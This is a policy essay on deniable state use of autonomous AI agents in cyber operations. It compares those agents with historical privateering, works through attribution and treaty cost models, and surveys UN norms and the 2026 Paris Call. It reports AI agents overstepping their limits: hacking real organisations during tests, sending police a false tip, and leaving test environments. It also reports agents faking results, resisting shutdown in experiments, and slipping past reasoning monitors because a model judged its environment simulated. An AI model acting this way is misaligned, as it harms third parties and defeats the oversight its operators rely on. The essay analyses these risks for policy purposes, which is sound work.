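In one case, a model trying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to the Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026), the model submitted the tip on 18 July. Anthropic, the model's operator, discovered it 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October. The police had not noticed the tip because their website had marked it as spam.

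More serious failures occurred in tests of hacking ability. In September Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems during such tests. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. Some of the models explained away strong evidence that their targets were real. Anthropic found recklessness and biased reasoning, but no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide their actions.

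The UK government's AI Security Institute had a similar experience after deliberately giving one of these models, Claude Mythos 5, internet access. In 9 of 43 test runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The research organisation METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

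These numbers do not show how often a state's agent would misbehave, since the 9 runs in 43 come from a single exercise. The testers had also switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking, but a state that wanted an agent for attacks would do the same. Anthropic thinks the behaviour in its four incidents is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling the model to conduct a cyberattack. The operator of a deniable agent would give it that instruction, so these tests resemble a state's use of AI more closely than an ordinary customer's.

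The second failure remains speculative. Models have resisted shutdown in experiments, but there is no publicly known case of an agent that kept running in the real world after its operator tried to stop it. The nearest case is from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack for a week. That does not show that OpenAI would have been unable to stop the agents.

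To survive without its operator, an agent would have to find its own computing power, coordinate its copies and resist attempts to remove it. *When AI Runs the Operations*, a Just Security article on autonomous cyber operations, treats this outcome as unlikely but very serious. It could result from a design flaw, interference by an adversary, or unexpected interactions between agents. The article also points out that the abilities an agent needs to defeat a victim's defences would help it resist being switched off. If so, the risk will grow as states build better agents.

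### How misconduct becomes a cost to the sponsor

A state faces consequences for its agent's misconduct only if the victim notices the attack, investigators trace it to whoever ran the agent and connect that operator to a government, and the victim's own government is willing to respond. A privateer's commission made most of these steps unnecessary because it named the responsible government.

The Philadelphia case shows how easily the process can fail at the start. The police learned of the false tip only because Anthropic told them, and nobody else was looking for it. An intelligence service whose agent had made the same mistake would have had strong reason to keep quiet.

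Tracing an attack is also becoming harder. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) explains that investigators have traditionally identified attackers partly by their habits. Thousands of agents, often indistinguishable from human users, may now act for one person, and machine-generated false signals can mislead an investigation. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, about 17,000 people were behind 1.5 million accounts.

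A state that uses a commercial model leaves a record of its instructions with the company that runs it, as happened in the 2025 espionage campaign. The state can avoid this if it has a good enough model to run on its own computers.

### What the law requires

The law of state responsibility determines when a government must answer for what someone else has done. Its usual starting point is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Under these articles a state is responsible for its officials, even when they exceed their orders, and for private persons if they act "on the instructions of, or under the direction or control of" the state.

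The International Court of Justice has read "control" narrowly. In 1986 it held that the United States was not responsible for abuses by the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, even though it had financed, trained and armed them. Nobody had proved that the United States had effective control of the operations in which the contras committed the abuses. In 1999 an appeals chamber of the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of overall control for organised armed groups, but the International Court kept its stricter test in 2007.

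An AI agent is neither an official nor a private person, but if intelligence officers run it themselves, a court could treat it as their tool and hold the state responsible for what they did with it. The state would be unlikely to escape responsibility by showing that the agent went further than the officers intended. It might still argue that an accident did not break the rule at issue, because some rules of international law depend on what a state knew or intended.

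The law is less clear when a proxy runs the agent. Suppose a ministry hires a firm to obtain records from a foreign port authority. The firm gives the task to an agent, which disables the port's cranes while it searches for the records. No person chose to stop the cranes. According to the International Law Commission's commentary, the question in such cases is whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. That question is reasonable for a hired guard who beats a trespasser, but it is much harder to answer for an agent whose operators let it decide how to get the records.

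The effective control test in the law on private persons also gives governments an incentive to supervise less. An official who approves each step of an operation creates evidence that the state controlled it. If he only names a goal and lets the proxy's agent do the rest, the victim has a weaker case, but the agent is more likely to do something nobody wanted.

An agent that nobody can stop raises a further problem, because the state no longer controls it when the damage occurs. The victim could argue that the state acted wrongly by releasing the agent and that this caused the later damage. No international court has yet decided such a case. Governments rarely wait for a court before responding to a cyberattack, but the law affects which responses they can defend as legal and how many allies will join them.

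### NotPetya

The best historical test of these drawbacks is NotPetya, a destructive program that did not use AI. On 27 June 2017, hackers from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, released it through the update system of accounting software that many Ukrainian businesses used. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their data by paying. It spread between computers without further instructions and soon left Ukraine through the networks of companies that did business there.

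The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall about 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers, and estimated its losses at up to $300 million. The American drug maker Merck lost about $870 million by an early estimate, and the delivery company FedEx about $400 million. An American government estimate put the total damage at more than $10 billion. The program also reached Russia, where the state oil company Rosneft and others reported attacks.

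NotPetya had features of both kinds of failure. It damaged Ukraine, as its operators intended, but it also spread far beyond Ukraine, and they could not call it back. They may not have regretted this, either because they wanted to punish foreign companies for doing business in Ukraine or because they did not care how far the program went. A state that is indifferent to damage abroad has no reason to give up a weapon because it causes such damage.

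Britain, the United States and several allies publicly blamed the Russian military for NotPetya in February 2018, almost eight months after the attack. The White House called it the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history and promised international consequences. In March the United States sanctioned Russian agencies and officials, partly because of the attack. These included the GRU, which had already been under American sanctions since 2016. The European Union sanctioned the responsible GRU unit in July 2020, and three months later American prosecutors charged six of its officers, who remained in Russia, where the United States could not arrest them.

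Russia denied responsibility and paid the victims nothing. Merck's insurers argued that its policies excluded acts of war, and Merck had to fight them in the New Jersey courts for years. No government found a way to make Russia pay Maersk or Merck, whereas Frederick II had made Britain pay for Prussian cargoes.

The penalties did not stop the GRU unit, which attacked websites and broadcasters in Georgia in October 2019, according to the British and American governments. The sanctions may still have had some effect, since Russia might otherwise have done more, and the Georgian attack did not spread around the world. But NotPetya shows that a state can release a program it cannot recall, do enormous damage to countries it is not fighting, be publicly identified, and still lose very little.

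### The expected cost of a hidden attack

A simple formula brings these considerations together:

expected cost = (probability of attribution × penalty) + damage to the sponsor's own side

The penalty includes compensation, sanctions and lost trade. Damage to the sponsor's own side is also an average weighted by probability, so a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million counts as $1 million.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operation is worth $30 million to the state sponsoring it but harms a company in a neutral country. If that country can establish who was responsible, it will impose a $100 million penalty. The sponsor also expects $1 million of damage at home.

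For a licensed privateer, attribution is nearly certain. At 95 per cent, the state's expected cost is $95 million plus $1 million, or $96 million, so the operation is not worth running. With a hidden agent that has a 10 per cent chance of attribution, the expected cost of the same misconduct is $10 million plus $1 million, or $11 million, and the state comes out $19 million ahead on average. The table adds three variations.

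| | Probability of attribution | Penalty | Damage to own side | Expected cost | Result after a $30m benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensed privateer | 95% | $100m | $1m | $96m | $66m loss |
| Hidden agent | 10% | $100m | $1m | $11m | $19m gain |
| Hidden agent, better attribution | 70% | $100m | $1m | $71m | $41m loss |
| Hidden agent, harm spreads home | 10% | $100m | $40m | $50m | $20m loss |
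| Hidden agent, certain attribution but weak penalty | 100% | $20m | $1m | $21m | $9m gain |

With a penalty of $100 million, the hidden agent stops being worthwhile once the probability of attribution passes 29 per cent, so investigators do not need to solve every case. But the last row shows that even certain attribution does not deter a state if the penalty is too small. Russia's experience after NotPetya was close to this, as was France's with the Danish complaints of 1704.

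The formula assumes that a government weighs all the drawbacks together, which it may not do. An intelligence service gets the credit for a successful operation, while the foreign ministry handles the complaints and exporters suffer the sanctions. If the service can decide alone, it may use an agent that does the country more harm than good.

### When the costs would be high enough

The risk of damage to its own side is a sponsor's most dependable reason for restraint, because it exists even if no victim can prove who sent the agent. A state whose hospitals and banks run on the same software as its enemy's has to consider that an agent might spread back to them. An adversary might also take over the agent and use it against the sponsor. China and the United States have a great deal to lose this way, far more than North Korea, which has few connected computers.

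War would be the most serious form of such damage. Just Security notes that decades of cyber operations between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because people were in charge and could pause or abort an operation. An agent that spread into the systems that control nuclear weapons, or seemed to be heading for them, could cause a crisis before anyone had time to explain. Deniability would make this worse, because the sponsor could not tell the other side that the intrusion was an accident without admitting that the agent was its own.

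A small chance of such a disaster could outweigh everything else. If an operation carried a one-in-ten-thousand risk of a war that would cost the sponsor $1 trillion, the expected damage would be $100 million, more than three times the benefit in the example. But nobody can measure this kind of risk. A cautious government might give up an agent because of it, while another might treat it as zero, particularly if many earlier operations had gone well.

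Diplomatic cost would give states a reason to renounce deniable AI agents where attacks could be reliably attributed and the injured state could do serious harm in return. Both conditions might hold if an agent damaged American or Chinese companies. They probably would not hold if it damaged a small country's port, because that country might lack the investigators to identify the sponsor and the trade to punish it. States could therefore stop using these agents against powerful countries while still using them against weaker ones.

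Most espionage would cause neither loss of control nor diplomatic damage. An agent that quietly copies a foreign ministry's files does not spread or break anything, and the victim may never find out. A victim that does find out may be reluctant to protest loudly about something its own intelligence services also do. States therefore have the strongest motive to give up destructive agents that spread by themselves, which are a much smaller class than deniable agents as a whole.

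### Better controls instead of renunciation

Even a state that worries about losing control of its agents may keep them and build better controls. For nearly two centuries, governments did the same with privateers, adjusting the rules in response to misconduct.

AI companies have reacted to their own incidents in a similar way. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic slowed or paused some of their work, "but neither is stopping". In October Anthropic switched off internet access in all its internal tests until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour, according to The Straits Times. Newer models also behaved better. When Anthropic recreated a test with no permitted solution, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared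 with about 30 per cent for two later models. A general who saw these figures might well decide to wait for the next model rather than give up AI agents.

Just Security recommends controls for governments too, including monitoring an agent's behaviour, a way to shut it down safely, and approval by senior officials for high-risk attacks. A complete ban is unlikely, according to the article, because the strategic incentives to use such agents are so strong. That forecast could change after a disaster, but it fits what Russia did after NotPetya and what the companies did after their tests went wrong.

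The controls may not work as well as their owners expect. Anthropic found that one set of new monitors, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would have missed the most serious of its four incidents. The model had reasoned that its environment was simulated, so the monitors classified its actions as causing no real harm. An intelligence officer who relied on an agent's own account of its work could make the same mistake.

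Control also conflicts with concealment. An officer can stop an agent before it reaches a hospital only if it reports back often enough and can receive his orders. Each message gives investigators another chance to trace the operation, and an enemy who discovers how to send the stop command could use it too. A government that feared losing control more than discovery could keep closer control of its agents, but it would have to accept that some of its denials would fail.

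## Whether states could strike a similar bargain over AI agents

A government that would never give up deniable AI agents on its own might do so if its rivals gave up theirs, or if it got something else in return. Britain renounced privateers on such terms, dropping its claim to a right to seize enemy goods on neutral ships in exchange for a general ban.

### When a state signs a ban

A state that means to keep its word has reason to sign a ban when

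dL + G > V + N

L is the loss a state expects from its rivals' use of the weapon, and d is the share of that loss, between 0 and 1, that the ban would prevent. G is what else the state gains by signing. V is the value of its own use of the weapon, and N is what it concedes to persuade others to join.

The table applies this to 1856. The points are invented, and only their relative size matters.

| | L | d | dL + G | V + N | Signs? |
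|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 50 | 0.6 | 30 + 5 = 35 | 5 + 15 = 20 | Yes |
| A small neutral such as Bremen | 10 | 0.6 | 6 + 10 = 16 | 1 + 0 = 1 | Yes |
| United States | 20 | 0.2 | 4 + 15 = 19 | 40 + 0 = 40 | No |

Britain had a large merchant fleet to lose to privateers (a high L) and a navy that left it little need for privateers of its own (a low V). But a ban could be expected to prevent only part of its losses (d well below 1), because the Americans might stay out. Privateering was worth almost nothing to Bremen (V near zero), so the gain in neutral rights was enough reason to sign. The United States had the lowest d, because British warships could still capture the merchant ships that British privateers left alone.

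The same sums show why the Marcy amendment failed. If protecting all private property at sea had raised the American G from 15 to 45, the United States would have gained 49 points, lost 40, and signed. But Britain would have had to stop its navy from capturing enemy merchant ships. Suppose this raised its N from 15 to 55, even after allowing for the greater safety of its own ships. American membership might have raised Britain's d to 0.9, but Britain would still have lost 60 points and gained only 50.

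### How hidden violations change the sums

Privateering could hardly have continued in secret, so the value of the ban in 1856 depended mostly on who signed. With deniable agents it also depends on how many signatories cheat:

d = share of the loss that signatories cause × share of their attacks that the ban stops

Suppose that China, Russia and the United States all sign, and that signatories cause 80 per cent of the losses. If they all comply, d is 0.8. If they secretly continue 60 per cent of their attacks, d falls to 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.32. The next table compares the two cases, again with invented points. China's G includes easier access to American chips, which is part of what the United States concedes.

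| | L | G | V + N | Gains if all comply (d = 0.8) | Gains with hidden violations (d = 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50 | 5 | 20 + 10 = 30 | 45, signs | 21, refuses |
| China | 40 | 10 | 30 + 5 = 35 | 42, signs | 22.8, refuses |
| Small state with few hackers | 10 | 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 13, signs | 8.2, signs |
| Weak state that depends on agents | 10 | 10 | 40 + 0 = 40 | 18, refuses | 13.2, refuses |

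On these figures the United States needs a d of at least 0.5, so signatories would have to stop nearly two-thirds of their attacks. Washington would also have to believe they had done so, which is harder. If it cannot tell a year with few intrusions from one with many well-hidden ones, it has to guess at d, and a cautious government will choose a low estimate.

A government that intends to cheat keeps most of V, and has to consider only the extra trouble of hiding and the expected penalty if someone proves what it did. If the weak state in the table puts these at 4 points, it signs too, because it gains 13.2 points by signing and loses only 4. A ban on a hidden weapon could therefore attract many signatures and prevent few attacks, while honest signatories gave up all of V. Walewski's list of adherents included states with no coast. A similar list for AI agents could be more misleading, because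 some of the states on it might be using them.

### Who stands where Britain stood

The United States comes closest to Britain's position in 1856. Its companies and public services give attackers an enormous number of targets, and it can use force without deniable agents because it has its own cyber services and the world's most powerful armed forces. China is also exposed and has alternatives, so a bargain would need both countries.

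The resemblance is weaker on V. The British navy could openly take over the work of privateers, whereas an American agency can copy a foreign ministry's files only in secret. Without deniable agents, the United States would have to give up some of this work or return it to human hackers, who are slower and cost more. American policy is moving away from renunciation. According to Just Security, the cyber strategy that the White House released in March 2026 promises to "rapidly adopt and promote agentic AI" for both defence and disruption.

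Weaker states could also answer as Marcy did. An Iranian diplomat might say that a ban on AI agents would leave the United States with thousands of trained hackers and Iran with few, and that Iran will sign when the powers give up all cyberattacks. The United States would probably refuse, much as Britain refused to restrain its navy. Iran's offer would be as self-interested as Pierce's was in 1854, but just as hard to answer on principle.

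### What the United States could concede

Britain's concession worked because other governments had wanted it for a century and could check whether Britain was honoring it. The closest equivalent today would be a limit on American cyber operations. Intelligence services sometimes reach a target through a third party, for example by breaking into a telephone company that carries the target's messages. The United States could offer a digital version of "free ships, free goods" by promising not to break into companies in neutral countries, even when they carry an enemy's data.

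Nobody could check whether the United States was keeping its promise. A Danish telephone company may never learn that an American agency has copied its traffic, whereas a Danish shipowner knew when a British cruiser had taken hemp from his ship. Foreign governments would therefore put little value on the promise, while the United States would bear the full burden of keeping it. Violations of a limit on destructive attacks would be easier to detect, since victims notice when their systems stop working, but they would still have to establish who was responsible.

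Other governments visibly want access to American AI models and computing power. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release because it could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Csernatoni and Pawlak describe how the company instead offered it, through a scheme called Project Glasswing, to organisations that maintain critical software, so that they could repair the flaws before others found them. In June it added 150 organisations in fifteen countries. A treaty could make this kind of early access a benefit of membership. Signatories could withhold it from states that stayed out, which is the feature Palmerston insisted on in 1856.

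However, a model that finds flaws for a defender also finds them for an attacker. In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, the same model was the first to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion, although it struggled against a network that people were actively defending. If the United States gave such a model to a government that later cheated, the cheating would be more effective and the United States' own L would rise.

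The governments receiving access would have doubts as well. In the summer of 2026, an American export-control directive required Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including those it employed, from two of its newest models. Csernatoni and Pawlak conclude that Washington can reorganise access abruptly and unilaterally, and they urge Europe to reduce its dependence on American models. After the directive, a French government would not give up much for a promise of access without some guarantee that it would last.

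Shared defence is the least demanding of the three concessions. Signatories could warn one another of attacks, send specialists to help members rebuild their systems, and pool the evidence that investigators use to identify attackers. Small states would gain most, because they often cannot investigate a serious attack alone. Pooled evidence would also raise d directly by making it riskier to cheat.

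But the most useful help is hard to limit to members. Once a software company repairs a flaw, the repair protects its customers in every country, including those that refused to sign. Members can keep evidence about attackers among themselves, but a member that secretly uses agents would then learn how the others detect them. Allies that already trust one another could still share such evidence, but the members of a treaty that included both China and the United States probably could not. A treaty that left out either country would prevent much less.

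### What could take the place of closed ports

The ban on privateering was more effective because captors could no longer sell prizes or take on supplies in neutral harbours. The operator of an AI agent also needs supplies, including a model, computers to run it on, and servers and accounts from which to attack, and usually has to pay for them. Model developers, cloud companies and payment services could refuse to serve customers they had reason to think were running hostile agents.

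By using AI companies' services for hacking, states have given those companies chances to intervene. Anthropic closed the accounts behind the 2025 espionage campaign when it identified them. Csernatoni and Pawlak report that APT28, a Russian government-backed group, attacked Ukrainian targets with a program that sent requests to an openly available model through the American company Hugging Face. Google has seen state-sponsored hackers from China, Iran and North Korea misuse its Gemini models. These governments all have their own hackers but still found it convenient to use foreign services.

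Refusal would change the incentives even for a state that had signed nothing. If it cut the value of agents to the weak state in the table from 40 points to 10, that state would have reason to join honestly, since it would gain 13.2 points even with hidden violations. If it stayed out, its agents would still be worth less. Closed ports had the same advantage over a promise, because they also made privateers less useful to states that had not signed.

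For criminal proxies, payment services come closest to the old prize market. A gang that works partly for a government and partly for itself has to turn its ransoms into money it can spend, so an exchange that refuses suspect cryptocurrency hinders it much as a harbour that refused prizes hindered a privateer. An intelligence service does not steal documents to sell them, so payment companies could make it harder for the service to rent servers but could not remove its motive for stealing.

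The comparison is also weak because Sweden and Denmark, which shut their harbours to the privateers of both sides, were neutral. Many of the companies that would have to refuse service are American or Chinese, and those countries are likely to use the agents themselves. An American cloud company would readily turn away the Russian military, but its own government is a customer and can put pressure on it. In February 2026 the US secretary of defense demanded unrestricted military use of Anthropic's models. The company refused to allow domestic mass surveillance or lethal targeting without human oversight, and the Department of Defense declared it a supply-chain risk. OpenAI received a military contract within hours. The dispute was not about cyberattacks, but it suggests that one company's refusal achieves little while another is willing to serve, just as a privateer could keep operating if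 one port stayed open.

Refusal can also be clumsy. A harbour master could identify a privateer by its guns and commission, but a company sees an account, perhaps in the name of a shell company, and work that may look like an ordinary security test. The American directive required Anthropic to exclude foreigners, but its effect was to disable the two models for every customer.

Some operators would escape control altogether. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without asking the developer again. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, and no one can recall the downloaded copies. Published models may be weaker than the best commercial ones, but a state can wait for them to improve.

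Operators could also evade controls on computing power by stealing it. An attacker who obtains a company's cloud password can run agents on machines that the company pays for. The cloud provider sees a trusted customer using more computing power, and may not discover the theft until someone disputes the bill. Operators could also rent capacity from small suppliers that make few checks on their customers, or buy graphics processors in ordinary shops.

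A state with its own data centres and a good enough model needs no foreign supplier for most of this. It may still want servers abroad to disguise where an attack comes from, and foreign companies could shut those down, but it could replace them quickly. The strongest states would therefore suffer least. Similarly, Britain had its own harbours around the world, while the Confederacy depended on foreign ones. Refusing service would work best against gangs and poorly equipped governments, and could do little to hold China or the United States to a promise.

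### What states have already promised

Governments have made some relevant promises, mostly before AI agents could carry out an attack.

In 2015 a United Nations group of government experts wrote that states "must not use proxies to commit internationally wrongful acts" with information technology. A later expert group repeated this in a 2021 report to the General Assembly. The sentence appears among the group's conclusions on international law, whereas its norms of responsible behaviour are voluntary. One of these norms asks states not to damage another country's critical infrastructure, such as hospitals and power grids, in breach of international law.

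The rule against proxies covers only some uses of AI agents. It applies if a state hires a firm that uses an agent to wreck a foreign port's computers, provided the attack breaks international law. If intelligence officers run the agent themselves, the rule doesn't apply because there is no proxy, although their state is still responsible for any unlawful act. Governments disagree about whether using an agent only to copy documents breaks any rule. The same paragraph of the 2021 report adds that accusations against a state "should be substantiated", and that tracing an attack to a country's territory may not be enough. These standards protect innocent governments, but they also let a guilty one demand evidence that the victim would rather keep secret.

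Another UN norm, the closest to port closure, is that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful cyber operations. A government that learns of such an operation, perhaps from the victim, should take reasonable steps to stop it, but it is not expected to monitor everything on its networks. A victim could, for example, ask the Netherlands to shut down a server from which an agent was attacking. The Dutch would not have to decide which state had sent the agent, just as a harbour master who turned away every privateer did not have to judge the war.

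Compliance has been poor. Russia's NotPetya attack came two years after the experts wrote the rules. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of meeting summaries from the UN's disarmament research institute, records that in July 2026 states were still reporting the use of proxies for plausible deniability, and that the distinctions between state operations, criminals and politically motivated hackers were becoming less clear. The speakers it cites, including European Union members, were describing other countries' conduct.

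### The American and Chinese pledge of 2015

In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping reached an agreement much more like a bargain. According to AFCEA's *United States and China Reach Cyber Espionage Agreement*, neither country would support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The pledge did not cover spying on governments or stealing a weapon design for an army. The two countries also agreed to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit* adds that senior officials were to meet twice a year to review how well each country had answered these requests.

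The signing condition fits this case well. Obama said at the announcement that the United States did not conduct economic espionage for commercial gain, according to a USC transcript. If so, the United States was giving up nothing, and its V was zero. China's V was large, but it was also under pressure to sign. Nine days earlier, Obama had called the alleged Chinese thefts an act of aggression that had to stop, and his government was preparing sanctions. Avoiding sanctions gave China a G that had nothing to do with safer networks.

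In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that groups it suspected of working from China were breaking into far fewer networks. The pledge cannot have started this decline, which began in mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. The groups might also have become better at hiding. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with stealing from technology companies in a campaign that had continued into that year, and said the men had worked with China's Ministry of State Security. The deputy attorney general accused China of breaking its promise, which China denied.

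The pledge does not mention AI, but it covers theft by any technical means, so it applies to one use of deniable agents. A Chinese agency would breach it by sending an AI agent to steal an American company's trade secrets for a Chinese competitor's benefit. Three years after the pledge, the American government had to infer a breach from investigations by companies and intelligence services. By then it was in a trade dispute with China, which gave both sides other reasons to accuse each other.

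### The UN talks and the Paris Call

A UN working group on cyber security finished four years of talks in July 2025. Its final report, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (United Nations, 2025), reaffirms eleven "voluntary, non-binding norms" and says that states are still discussing proposals for new ones. Its paragraph on AI mentions malicious software written by AI, faked recordings and how easily less skilled attackers can now operate, but not agents that conduct operations themselves. The group worked by consensus, so any member could block a stricter text, whereas in 1856 seven governments could agree among themselves and then invite the rest. Bean, in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, calls the agreement a breakthrough given the disagreements between states, but finds that they weakened important language on carrying out the norms.

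A permanent body, the Global Mechanism, has taken over the talks. At its first full session, in July 2026, several states described AI as a force multiplier that speeds up attacks and finds flaws automatically. A group led by Australia and Egypt will study new threats to critical infrastructure, and it would be a natural place to discuss autonomous agents. But some states asked the mechanism not to duplicate other UN talks on AI. If those talks in turn leave cyber operations to the mechanism, both may omit autonomous agents. Lopez Conte (2026) tries to connect the two fields in *From Cyberspace to AI*, a UNIDIR study that draws lessons from cyber security for future discussions of military AI.

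The most recent agreement is the Paris Call for AI safety and security, which governments and companies signed on 9 November 2026. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six states and ten companies and said others could still join. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine states, including Britain and Japan, and nine companies. China, Russia and the United States appear on neither list.

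The signatories promise common methods for testing advanced models, and they want to share warnings of serious cyber incidents and of cases in which people lose control of an AI system. The developers that signed, including Anthropic, Hugging Face, Microsoft and OpenAI, commit to mechanisms that can shut down models "within their control". These mechanisms would help developers refuse service, but they would not shut down a copy that a state had downloaded or stolen. Developers only acknowledge the risk of safeguards being removed from published models.

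No clause of the Paris Call restricts what governments themselves do with AI agents. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA says the text lacks teeth. It also lacks the terms that drew states into the Declaration of 1856, because governments that join get no rights that others lack and do not have to give up a weapon.

| Commitment | What it asks of states | Does it cover a state's use of autonomous agents? |
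|---|---|---|
| UN rule against proxies (2015, repeated 2021) | Not to use proxies for internationally wrongful acts | Only if a proxy runs the agent and the act is unlawful |
| UN norm on critical infrastructure | Not to damage it in breach of international law | Yes, for such damage, but the norm is voluntary |
| American and Chinese pledge (2015) | Not to steal trade secrets for companies' benefit | Yes, for such theft |
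| Paris Call (2026) | To cooperate on testing, standards and warnings | No |

Just Security points out that cyber arms control has made little progress and that states have not yet agreed on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. Instead of a complete ban, it recommends that states confirm that existing norms apply to AI agents and promise not to use them against the systems that control nuclear weapons.

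The promise about nuclear weapons passes the signing test more easily than a general ban. L is enormous, because the loss could be a nuclear war, and most governments would give up few operations by leaving these systems alone. With an L of 500 points, a V of 5 and no concessions, a state would gain from signing even if the promise prevented only 2 per cent of the expected loss. The states that matter most are also few and know one another. They would still have to agree on which systems the promise covered. Some military satellites and communication networks carry both nuclear orders and ordinary traffic, and a government might be unwilling to tell its rivals which ones.
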